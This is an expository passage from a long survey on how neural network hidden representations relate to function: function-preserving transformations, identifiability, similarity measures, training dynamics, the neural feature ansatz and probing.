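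These theorems concern linear networks. Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for ReLU networks, so Braun and colleagues ran experiments. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until its activations on 1,024 training images, laid out as a grid, resembled a picture of two elephants. They required the network's predicted label to stay the same on every training image, and it did.

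Keeping labels is a looser requirement than keeping outputs, since a network can change all its scores and still rank the same digit first. A stricter version of the experiment used only transformations that preserve the outputs exactly, and it still produced a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the digit classes. That version is better evidence that one input-output function can have many hidden representations.

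They also compared networks trained from eight random starts with altered copies. They made each copy by rescaling, duplicating units, adding units with no outgoing weight, or changing input weights in directions that never occur in the data. Pixels in the corner of an MNIST image, for example, are always blank, so the weights from them can take any value without affecting an output on the dataset. Input noise harmed only the copies with this last change, because it put nonzero values into the blank pixels. Weight noise left those copies no worse than the originals but harmed the other three kinds. It harmed the copies with duplicated units least, because the errors in a unit and its duplicate partly average out.

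So robustness to weight noise may be one reason hidden layers reflect their tasks. But it applies only to some networks, and a researcher can't assume that the network at hand is one of them.

This affects two common ways of comparing networks with each other or with brains. One fits a linear map that predicts one system's activations from the other's. The other correlates the two systems' similarity matrices. Braun and colleagues applied both to networks that moved at random through the set of solutions. How well the linear map predicted activations depended mainly on which classes of solution they compared, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. The correlations between similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably whenever either network was a general or least-squares solution. When both were minimum-norm solutions, the correlations were steady, but a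 network from one minimum-norm class correlated imperfectly with a network from the other even when they computed the same function.

### What the outputs do fix

Even given the results so far, a model's outputs can constrain its hidden layers. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, for a large family of models, the outputs determine the last hidden layer up to an invertible linear map.

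In this family, the model turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, assigns each possible answer $y$ a vector $g(y)$ of the same length, and gives the answer the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form, with $f(x)$ as the activation just before the final step and $g(y)$ as the output weights for token $y$. Ordinary classifiers often have it too.

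The proof is short. Suppose two models, one marked with a prime and one with a star, give the same probability to every answer on every input. Take two answers $a$ and $b$ and compare the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\big(g'(a) - g'(b)\big)\cdot f'(x) = \big(g^*(a) - g^*(b)\big)\cdot f^*(x).$$

Now collect $M$ such pairs of answers and put the difference vectors into the columns of two square matrices, $L'$ and $L^*$. The equations together say that $L'^\top f'(x) = L^{*\top} f^*(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, then

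$$f'(x) = A f^*(x), \qquad A = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^{*\top},$$

with the same $A$ for every input.

The *diversity condition* requires the matrices to be invertible, which takes at least $M + 1$ possible answers. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of at most a couple of thousand entries. The digit network with 16 units in its last hidden layer doesn't, since it has 10 answers and would need 17. The differences between its output weight vectors span at most nine dimensions, so its activations could vary in at least seven others without affecting the relative probabilities of the digits.

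Even where the theorem applies, $A$ can be any invertible matrix, as $Q$ can in a linear network. Lengths, angles, nearest neighbours and the responses of single units can therefore all change. The outputs determine only the properties of the last layer that every such matrix preserves. For example, four activations that form a parallelogram will still form one, and if some weighted sum of activations separates two classes of input, another weighted sum will separate them after the change.

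The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes of GPT-2 and measured how closely a linear map could relate the activations of each pair of models. As expected, the last hidden layers matched much better than the three earlier layers they tried. The comparison is suggestive but not a strict test, because the four models have layers of different widths and don't give identical probabilities.

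Real models never agree exactly in their outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that near-agreement doesn't guarantee similar representations, at least when agreement is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

In two dimensions, their construction places the answers' vectors around a circle, and each input's activation points towards the vector for its correct answer. A second model has the same vectors in a shuffled order, with each group of activations moved along with its answer. Both models give the right answers. As the answers' vectors grow longer, the probabilities both models assign to the right answers approach 1, and the divergence between their output distributions shrinks towards zero. The activations stay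 fixed, and for suitable shuffles no linear map turns one model's activations into the other's.

The exact theorem doesn't have this problem because it uses the ratio between every pair of probabilities, including pairs of wrong answers that both models consider extremely unlikely. The divergence and the usual training error give such answers almost no weight. Nielsen and colleagues likewise found that some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, performed similarly well but had substantially different last layers. They also define a stricter distance between models, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and answers. Models that are close by this distance are guaranteed to have similar activations. In their experiments with synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar activations.

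Similar activations are a more reliable sign of similar function than the reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compared functional and representational similarity relative to families of simple maps, such as rotations. Where activations were almost identical up to such a map, the ratio of accuracies was almost always above 0.95, but high functional similarity was also common where activations differed greatly. Activations alone don't determine outputs, because keeping a hidden layer and replacing the output weights gives a different function. Braun and colleagues therefore describe function and representation as dissociable in both directions.

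### Describing a network without its hidden coordinates

Another response is to look for a description of the network's processing that function-preserving transformations leave unchanged. *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (Armenta and Jodoin, 2020) takes this approach using quiver representations, a concept from algebra. A *quiver* is a collection of points joined by arrows, and a *quiver representation* assigns a vector space to each point and a linear map to each arrow. This algebraic use of "representation" implies nothing about content. If every space has one dimension, each map is multiplication by a number, so a network's weights form a quiver representation with units as points and connections as arrows. The network consists of this quiver representation and its activation functions.

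In this setting, rescaling becomes a change of basis, which gives each hidden unit a nonzero factor $\tau$. Inputs, biases and outputs keep a factor of 1. The change of basis multiplies each weight by the factor of the unit it leads to, divided by the factor of the unit it comes from, and replaces each hidden unit's activation function $f(z)$ with $\tau f(z/\tau)$. Armenta and Jodoin prove that this leaves the network's outputs unchanged for any activation function. Positive factors leave ReLU unchanged, which recovers ordinary rescaling, while a negative factor turns ReLU into $\min\{z, 0\}$.

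They then build a second quiver representation for each input. An arrow from an input coordinate carries its original weight times that coordinate, and an arrow from a hidden unit carries its original weight times the ratio of the unit's activation to its value before the activation function. For ReLU, the ratio is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. Feeding a list of ones through this linear network gives the original network's output for that input. One can recover every activation from the second representation, so it contains at least as much information as the activations do, and it also includes how the units connect.

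Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, studies what remains when all the paths through this object collapse into one table, the *knowledge matrix*. For an ordinary layered ReLU network, it is a rearrangement of the affine map $Jx + c$ that gives the outputs near the input $x$:

$$M(x) = \big[\, J\,\mathrm{diag}(x) \;\big|\; c \,\big].$$

$M$ has one row per output, one column per input coordinate and a last column for biases, and each row adds up to the corresponding output. For the two-unit adding network, $M$ is (1, 1, 0) on the input (1, 1). After the rescaling, the first path contributes 1 × 10 × 0.1 and the second contributes 1 × 0.1 × 10, so $M$ is still (1, 1, 0). It doesn't change because every factor that $Q$ introduces on the way into a unit cancels on the way out.

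For ReLU and similar networks, two networks that compute the same function in some neighbourhood of an input have the same knowledge matrix there, even if their architectures differ, unless the input is on a boundary between regions. Conversely, if no input coordinate is zero, the matrix determines the function in that neighbourhood. Activations at a single input can differ between networks that compute the same function, and they don't determine the function. For example, if the hidden activations are (1, 1), output weights of (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give 2, but the two networks respond differently to nearby inputs.

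The knowledge matrix depends only on the input-output function near $x$, so it contains no information about the hidden layer beyond what that function determines. Armenta gives an example of two ReLU networks that each have two hidden units and compute $3\max\{x, 0\}$. In one, the units contribute $\max\{x, 0\}$ and $2\max\{x, 0\}$, and in the other, each contributes $1.5\max\{x, 0\}$. No rescaling or reordering of the units turns one network into the other, yet their knowledge matrices agree on every input. Armenta also notes that the matrix's first columns match the result of a long-standing attribution method, which multiplies each input coordinate by the gradient of the output. The matrix is therefore useful for studying how the input affects the output locally, but it doesn't replace the hidden representation, because it achieves its invariance by leaving the hidden layer out.

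### How similarity measures and detectors fared

Many researchers would reply that they compare activations using measures that ignore harmless differences in coordinates. Armenta tested such measures on three image classifiers, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. Armenta made 50 copies of each by rescaling the units with random factors between 0 and 2, then compared each copy's last hidden layer with the original's on 25,000 photographs.

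Eight of the nine measures returned a usable value. One of the eight compared outputs and was practically zero, as it should be for networks with the same function. The other seven compared activations, and all showed a difference. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score that equals 1 for a perfect match, was 0.90 to 0.94. The rank correlation between tables of pairwise distances was 0.84 to 0.96. Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains after the best rotation, was 23 to 30 per cent of its maximum. The seven aren't all independent, since one is CKA expressed as an angle.

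This failure is modest, because CKA scores were still far higher for the rescaled copies than for anything else in the comparison. They were only 0.36 to 0.54 between different architectures and at most 0.06 between a trained network and an untrained one. The exact figures also depend on the range of random factors, and a wider range would have moved the activations further. Raw canonical correlation analysis, which wasn't tested, would have ignored the rescaling because it disregards every invertible linear map, but this also makes it miss differences that other researchers want to measure. Defining representation as a pattern of similarities therefore requires deciding which differences the similarity measure should count.

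In Armenta's tests, the knowledge matrix did worse than ordinary activations at detecting adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has subtly altered so that a network misclassifies them. Leblanc and colleagues had proposed using it for this purpose in 2024. Armenta tried six kinds of detector against 16 attacks on AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Five of the six did better with the last hidden layer than with the knowledge matrix, and the sixth was close to chance with both. When each representation was paired with its best detector for each attack, the hidden layer scored higher on all 16, averaging 0.918 against 0.798, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

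A second test used the affine map behind the matrix to calculate how to change an image so that the network would assign it to another class. All 54 attempts failed. The calculated changes were so large that they moved the image into a region with a different affine map.

The detection result is compatible with the fact that activations depend on arbitrary choices and the knowledge matrix doesn't. An engineer fits a detector to one network with one set of weights, so those choices stay fixed. Some detectors would also give the same results if the choices changed. A Mahalanobis detector, for instance, measures how unusual an activation is relative to the spread of normal ones, and it would give the same scores if it were refitted to the full activation vectors of a rescaled copy of the network. For many purposes, the conclusion only needs to hold after the transformation, and it can do so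 even if the activations change.

### Whether the freedom matters for a single trained network

That suggests a more general reply to all these results. A researcher studying a particular trained network has its weights on disk, and its activations are as definite as any other fact about it. If one of its units responds to curves, that remains true even if another network produces the same outputs without such a unit. On this view, the freedom to vary hidden representations without changing the outputs is a problem for comparing networks but hardly matters for studying one.

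The reply is right about the activations themselves and about experiments that change an activation and then run the rest of the same network, but it doesn't cover inferences from activations to function. In the rescaled adding network, the activations for (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. A researcher who looked only at the hidden layer might conclude that the network hardly distinguishes the two inputs. Yet its outputs are 2 and 0, because the second output weight is a hundred times the first. The researcher would be making this mistake about a single network, without comparing it to another. Researchers can avoid the mistake by including the layer's outgoing weights in the analysis, or by relying only on properties that the transformations can't change.

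Work on a single network also involves comparison more often than the reply implies. A developer who trains a model further gets new weights, but may want to keep using the same *probe*, a small model trained to predict some property from the activations. Braun and colleagues trained a linear readout on a network's hidden layer, then let the weights drift among solutions to the same task, and the readout's error rose quickly. They suggest that the same may be true of brains, where the neural activity that accompanies a stable behaviour often drifts over time. Claims that a task *requires* a certain hidden representation face a similar problem, because a single transformation that changes the representation but preserves the function may be enough to disprove them.

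The transformations show which hidden layers are possible for a given function, but not which ones training is likely to produce. Nobody would expect ordinary training to produce an elephant pattern, for example. Braun and colleagues say that their analysis does not address how a network arrives at its weights, and they note that gradient descent may well favour the low-norm solutions whose similarity matrices the task determines.

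## Which hidden representation training produces

Gradient descent starts from particular weights and changes them in small steps, so it reaches only some of the solutions that fit the data. The smallest example is a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no activation function, whose output for input $x$ is $w_2 w_1 x$. If the correct output equals the input, every pair of weights with $w_1 w_2 = 1$ fits exactly. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps $w_2^2 - w_1^2$ constant. If both weights start at 0.01, they both grow to 1, and the hidden unit's response to every input becomes a hundred times larger. If $w_1$ starts at 10 and $w_2$ at 0, they end at about 10.0005 and 0.1, and the hidden unit responds almost exactly as it did before training.

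### Lazy training and feature learning

Researchers call the second outcome *lazy training* and the first *feature learning*. In lazy training, the weights move so little relative to their starting size that the output stays close to a first-order approximation,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\theta_0$ for their starting values. The gradient in this formula depends on the input but not on anything the network has learned. It acts as the fixed feature map $\phi$ of a kernel method, and training only decides how much each of its entries counts. Large initial weights favour this regime. So do very wide layers under the usual scalings, because thousands of units can each change slightly and still alter the output a great deal. Small initial weights and narrower layers favour feature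 learning, in which the hidden feature maps come to reflect the task.

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces. They froze the first layer of one network at its random starting weights, an extreme form of lazy training, and trained every layer of the other. Both networks fitted the training photographs equally well, but the fully trained one made far fewer mistakes on new photographs. Its first-layer weights had also formed a pattern shaped like glasses.

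In another of their experiments, a single network seems to have passed from one regime to the other. The training set had 500 aeroplanes and 53 trucks, and each image had a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The network first reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the training images and about 80 per cent on a balanced test set, without any visible feature learning. As training continued, the first layer gave more weight to the star's pixels and test accuracy rose to 99.38 per cent, a change that training accuracy alone would not have shown.

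The constant in the one-unit example has a general version. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, use the known result that in a linear network of any depth, gradient descent with very small steps preserves

$$W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1} - W_\ell W_\ell^\top$$

for each pair of neighbouring layers. Training therefore keeps a permanent record of any imbalance between the layers' initial weights. *Weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, erases that record. With decay strength $\lambda$, the imbalance shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so the weights of 10 and 0.1 would slowly approach each other.

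### How small initial weights let the data set the similarities

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) found an exact solution for the training of a two-layer linear network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and is trained to output its properties. In a simple example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and there are seven properties. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own.

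If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally common, and each step is small, the weights change according to

$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top(\Sigma - W_2W_1), \qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt} = (\Sigma - W_2W_1)W_1^\top,$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale and $\Sigma$ records which properties go with which items. The bracket is the part of $\Sigma$ that the network has yet to learn. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits $\Sigma$ into *modes*:

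$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top .$$

Each $v_\alpha$ gives every item a position along one distinction, $u_\alpha$ gives the properties that go with that distinction, and $s_\alpha$ is its strength. For the four items, the first mode covers what they have in common and has strength $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$. The animal–plant mode has strength $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. The modes that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose each have strength 1.

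From small initial weights, the network learns each mode independently. Its current strength $a$ in the network's input-output map follows

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

Growth is slow while $a$ is tiny, then fast, and it stops when $a$ reaches $s$. The whole rise takes about $(\tau/s)\ln(s/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the starting value. Stronger modes therefore finish earlier, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates canaries from salmon. An older simulation of a nonlinear network, which the theory was meant to explain, showed the same order. This order also causes temporary errors. For example, partway through training, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly goes up, because it has learned that salmon resemble canaries but not yet how they differ.

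The hidden layer follows from the same solution. At every moment the weights have the form

$$W_1 = Q\sqrt{A}\,V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{A}\,Q^{-1},$$

where $U$ and $V$ collect the $u_\alpha$ and $v_\alpha$, and $A$ holds the current strengths. The invertible matrix $Q$ is the freedom that lets networks with the same outputs have different hidden layers. Small initial weights remove most of it. They make the imbalance between the layers almost zero, training keeps it there, and the two formulas can balance only if $Q$ is a rotation or reflection $R$. With one input unit per item, the activations are $H = R\sqrt{A}\,V^\top$, and the similarity matrix is

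$$H^\top H = V\sqrt{A}\,R^\top R\,\sqrt{A}\,V^\top = VAV^\top .$$

$R$ has cancelled, and the remaining terms come only from the data. At the end of training, the dot product of an item's activation vector with itself is 1.59. The dot product is 0.59 for canary and salmon, and 0.23 for canary and oak. The minimum weight-norm solution has these same similarities. The activations of individual units still depend on $R$, and therefore on the random initialization.

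Saxe and colleagues checked this with four networks of 32 hidden units, trained on data with this structure. Two networks with very small initial weights ended up with different responses in individual units but nearly identical similarity matrices. Two with large initial weights learned the same input-output map but had different similarity matrices. Saxe and colleagues speculate that similar activity patterns across human brains, and between humans and monkeys, might reflect a similarly efficient use of connection strengths.

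An item's place in the hidden layer depends on the whole dataset, including facts about other items. Adding a property that only the canary and the rose have, such as "brightly coloured", changes the two weakest modes. One of them now groups canary with rose and salmon with oak, although the salmon's own properties are the same.

The theory also accounts for shapes other than hierarchies. If items lie on a ring and neighbours share more properties, the modes are sine and cosine waves, and a sine and cosine of the same frequency together place the items on a circle in activation space. This may explain the circle of weekdays in language models. If the words for neighbouring days occur in more similar contexts than the words for distant days, the statistics of text have the same ring structure, and the same algebra would produce a circle. But a transformer is very different from a two-layer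 linear network, so the argument would need testing on the actual word statistics and training procedure.

### The neural feature ansatz

No comparable solution exists for ReLU networks in general. Radhakrishnan and colleagues instead proposed a rule that trained layers seem to follow. They call it an *ansatz*, the mathematical term for an educated guess at the form of an answer.

The rule relates two matrices. If $W$ is a layer's weight matrix and $h$ is the input to that layer, then $W^\top W$, the *neural feature matrix*, describes which directions of $h$ the layer amplifies. For any direction $z$, $z^\top W^\top W z$ is the squared length of $Wz$. The other matrix is the *average gradient outer product*,

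$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top,$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input for training example $i$ and $\nabla f(h_i)$ lists how fast the network's output changes as each entry of $h_i$ changes. Here $z^\top G z$ is the average squared sensitivity of the output to a small change in direction $z$. According to the ansatz,

$$W^\top W \propto G^{\alpha}$$

for some positive power $\alpha$, so a layer amplifies the directions that matter to the output. The 2022 version of the rule has no power, which amounts to $\alpha = 1$. Later work such as *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses $\alpha = \tfrac12$.

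The main evidence comes from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. In four tasks with photographs of faces, it was at least 0.97 in the first layer. These figures describe what training added to the weights. For the tabular tasks, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing the matrices, so the full weights of a layer that starts with large random values may not match as well.

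Researchers can also use the ansatz to find what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick with 90.79 per cent accuracy, but both matrices gave most weight to pixels around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 per cent, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 per cent.

For linear networks, the rule is a theorem. If a two-layer network's weights are balanced, so that $W_2^\top W_2 = W_1W_1^\top$, then

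$$G = W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2 W_1 = W_1^\top W_1 W_1^\top W_1 = (W_1^\top W_1)^2,$$

and $W_1^\top W_1$ is the square root of $G$. With one input unit per item, $W_1^\top W_1$ is also the hidden similarity matrix and $G$ is the similarity matrix of the outputs, so this is the same relation that Saxe and colleagues had found between hidden and output similarities. Tansley and colleagues extend the proof to $L$ layers, where the power is $1/L$. With unbalanced initial weights, the relation still emerges if weight decay is strong enough. In their experiments momentum, a setting that carries part of each step over into the next, made it emerge sooner, and extra layers made it emerge later.

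They also trained ordinary ReLU networks on a function of 20 inputs that varied along only five directions. The first-layer weights concentrated on about five directions, more clearly with 8,192 training examples than with 2,048. This is good evidence that the data shape the first layer of nonlinear networks too, though the experiment tests only one consequence of the rule.

### Where the ansatz fails

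A small counterexample from Tansley and colleagues uses the function $\max\{x_1, 0\} + \max\{x_2, 0\}$, which two ReLU units compute exactly, one for each input. Each input feeds its own unit, so $W^\top W$ has zeros off the diagonal. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, then

$$G = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

because both inputs affect the output whenever both are positive. No positive power of this matrix has zeros off the diagonal. Adding a third unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero makes the ansatz hold perfectly, with $\alpha = 1$. A unit that affects no output can therefore decide whether a network satisfies the rule.

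The network in that example was constructed, but *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure that training produces. The target function was $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, and nearly every training input was (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, small changes to $x_3$ or $x_4$ have no effect on the output, so $G$ almost entirely reflects $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network still has to learn the $x_3x_4$ term from the rare other inputs, and that term needs larger weights because its coefficient is fifty times larger. After training, the cosine similarity between $W^\top W$ and $G$ was below 0.068.

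They propose a replacement that follows from what it means for training to finish. With weight decay, training stops changing $W$ only when the pull of the data exactly cancels the decay. Multiplying that condition by $W^\top$ gives

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\nabla_h \ell_i)\,h_i^\top,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the error on example $i$. In the case above, the two sides had a cosine similarity of 0.994. On two standard image datasets, they generally matched better than the two sides of the ansatz did. The formula has limits of its own, since it requires weight decay and fits poorly for most of training. It also holds at every stopping point, good or bad, which makes it a check on the final weights more than an account of how the network reached them. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, come closer to such an account. They trace the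 original correlation to the way gradient descent's weight changes interact with a layer's values before the activation function, and analyse the early part of training.

Even where the ansatz holds exactly, it does not determine the responses of a layer's individual units, because multiplying $W$ on the left by a rotation matrix changes those responses but not $W^\top W$.

### Features that take up unequal shares of the activations

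*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tests whether a trained network gives equal room to properties that it computes equally well and that matter equally to its task. The paper uses "feature" in the content sense. The first network received 32 binary inputs and had to compute two features, each with a separate output. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

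They measured each feature's share of the last hidden layer by predicting the activations from the feature's value alone:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of }\|h(x) - \hat h(x)\|^2}{\text{average of }\|h(x)\|^2}.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector minus its overall mean, and $\hat h(x)$ is the best linear prediction of it from the feature. The network reached perfect accuracy on new inputs for both features, but the easy one explained far more of the variance. A plot along the two directions of greatest variation showed two clusters matching the easy feature and almost no sign of the hard one. Anyone relying on that plot would have concluded that the network did only the easy task.

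Learning order explains part of the gap. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's share kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The rest of the gap seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. A network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by combining "at least one" with "not both", or by combining "only the first" with "only the second". Each method leaves different intermediate results in the activations, and $R^2$ for the final answer misses much of that activity. Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs. With simultaneous training, a large gap remained. When they also trained the hard feature first, the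 gap disappeared or, in some cases, reversed slightly in favour of the hard feature. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), gives the same two explanations and adds that all the natural ways of representing a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation.

Features also tended to take a larger share of the variance if they were more common in the training data or if a transformer had to output them earlier in a sequence. Lampinen and colleagues found these tendencies across several architectures and optimisers, though some combinations weakened or reversed them. A feature's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Larger output weights evidently made up for smaller activations, as they did in the rescaled adding network.

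### One image from two very different networks

If learning order affects how much room a feature gets, it might also affect how a network computes that feature. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and output its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces one image. Each hidden unit's feature map is also an image, so a reader can see the unit's entire response.

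Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The site showed 15 images at a time, and the visitor picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the weights of the networks that generated those images and occasionally added units or connections. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue from. Nobody set a target, and over many generations this process produced images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

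Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps of gradient descent on all the pixels of a 256 by 256 image, the new network's skull looked the same as the original.

The hidden units differ between the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units form an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means that the network computes one regularity several times in separate pieces, and "entangled" means that changing one aspect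 of the image disturbs others.

They then varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved skull network, changing some single weights opened the mouth or made one eye wink, and most changes preserved the symmetry. Changing one weight in the apple network swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, every weight they varied distorted the image in ways that had no clear meaning. They chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, and released the full set.

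Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network is orderly in some other set of coordinates. Re-plotting its activations along the directions of greatest variation made them look only slightly more orderly, and varying the weights along random directions gave the same result as before. Disorder also appeared in networks made only of ReLU units. These checks make it unlikely that a simple rotation explains the disorder, though they can't rule out every other way of describing the network.

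The cause is harder to establish. Picbreeder differed from gradient descent in that it had no target, people did the selecting, its networks grew gradually, and its intermediate images came in a different sequence. Kumar and colleagues emphasise the sequence, because the skull's ancestors became symmetric long before any of them resembled a skull, and later changes built on that symmetry. They don't blame gradient descent as such. When Woolley and Stanley had earlier used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm with a Picbreeder image as the target, it produced more bloated networks than the originals. This suggests that pursuing a fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm.

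How a network is trained may also affect its representation. Weight decay removes the effects of unbalanced initial weights in linear networks, but the published settings don't list it, and Kumar and colleagues accept that regularisation might reduce the disorder. They also leave open what would happen if a network had to draw many skulls instead of one. Training on a single image does not favour weights that could also draw a winking skull.

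Their argument is much weaker when they extend it to language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese, which they take as a sign that it used separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 doesn't make that mistake. They reply that its representation could still be fractured even when its answers are correct, as in the network trained on the skull image. That is possible, but by the same reasoning a few wrong answers can't establish fracture, since many different internal failures could produce them. In the skull experiment, they could settle the question for one image because they could see how every hidden unit responded to every input.

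## Representation as information that can be decoded

A language model has too many units and possible inputs for anyone to view its feature maps one by one, as Kumar and colleagues did with the skull, so researchers usually test for one property at a time. They label a set of inputs with the property, such as whether each sentence is true, record a layer's activations, and train a probe to predict the labels from them. If the probe also succeeds on inputs outside its training set, they say that the layer represents the property. Under this definition, a layer represents a property if someone can predict the property from the layer's activations.

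This definition is easy to apply, and its results don't change under an invertible linear transformation of the activations, because a linear probe can compensate by adjusting its weights. But it doesn't specify what kind of decoder is allowed, and with no limit on the decoder, almost every layer counts as representing almost everything.

### Why the decoder needs a limit

Shannon's *mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another:

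$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

$H(Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who knows $Z$. Let $X$ be the input, $h(X)$ a layer's activation and $Y$ a property. The activation depends only on the input, so

$$I(Y; h(X)) \le I(Y; X).$$

By the *data-processing inequality*, no layer contains more information about a property than the input does. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, credits Pimentel and colleagues with pointing out this consequence for probing in 2020. If distinct inputs give distinct activations, the layer also contains no less information than the input, because an ideal observer could work out which input produced each activation.

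Some layers lose information. The first layer of the same-or-different network, for example, keeps only the differences within pairs. But on a finite collection of photographs, even a layer with random weights will usually give each photograph its own activation. By Shannon's measure, such a layer has all the information about which photographs show cats, and so do the raw pixels.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it is useless to anyone who can't break the cipher. Their solution is to choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted decoders, such as all linear probes, and to define *usable information* as

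$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z), \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\big].$$

Here $f[Z](Y)$ is the probability that decoder $f$ assigns to the correct label given $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the corresponding entropy when decoders receive no input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon mutual information. With a smaller family, processing $Z$ can increase usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decrypting a message.

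For example, suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the property is whether they are equal. The best linear probe gives each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero. If the network adds a unit that computes the product of the two numbers, a linear probe can read the answer from that unit, and the usable information rises to one bit. The Shannon information is one bit in both cases.

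The usual argument for linear probes is that the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so any of its units could pick up whatever a linear probe can decode. This makes usable information a reasonable measure of what Baker and colleagues call states that a system *could* use. But the researcher still chooses the family of decoders, and whether a property counts as present can depend on that choice.

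### Separating the layer's contribution from the probe's

A flexible probe may learn the task from its own training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this with a *control task*. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, the experimenter gives every distinct word a random tag and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

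Linear probes were about as accurate at tagging as small neural networks, and more selective. The neural networks were more accurate at the harder task of predicting which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others. Hewitt and Liang could make the networks more selective with a small loss of accuracy.

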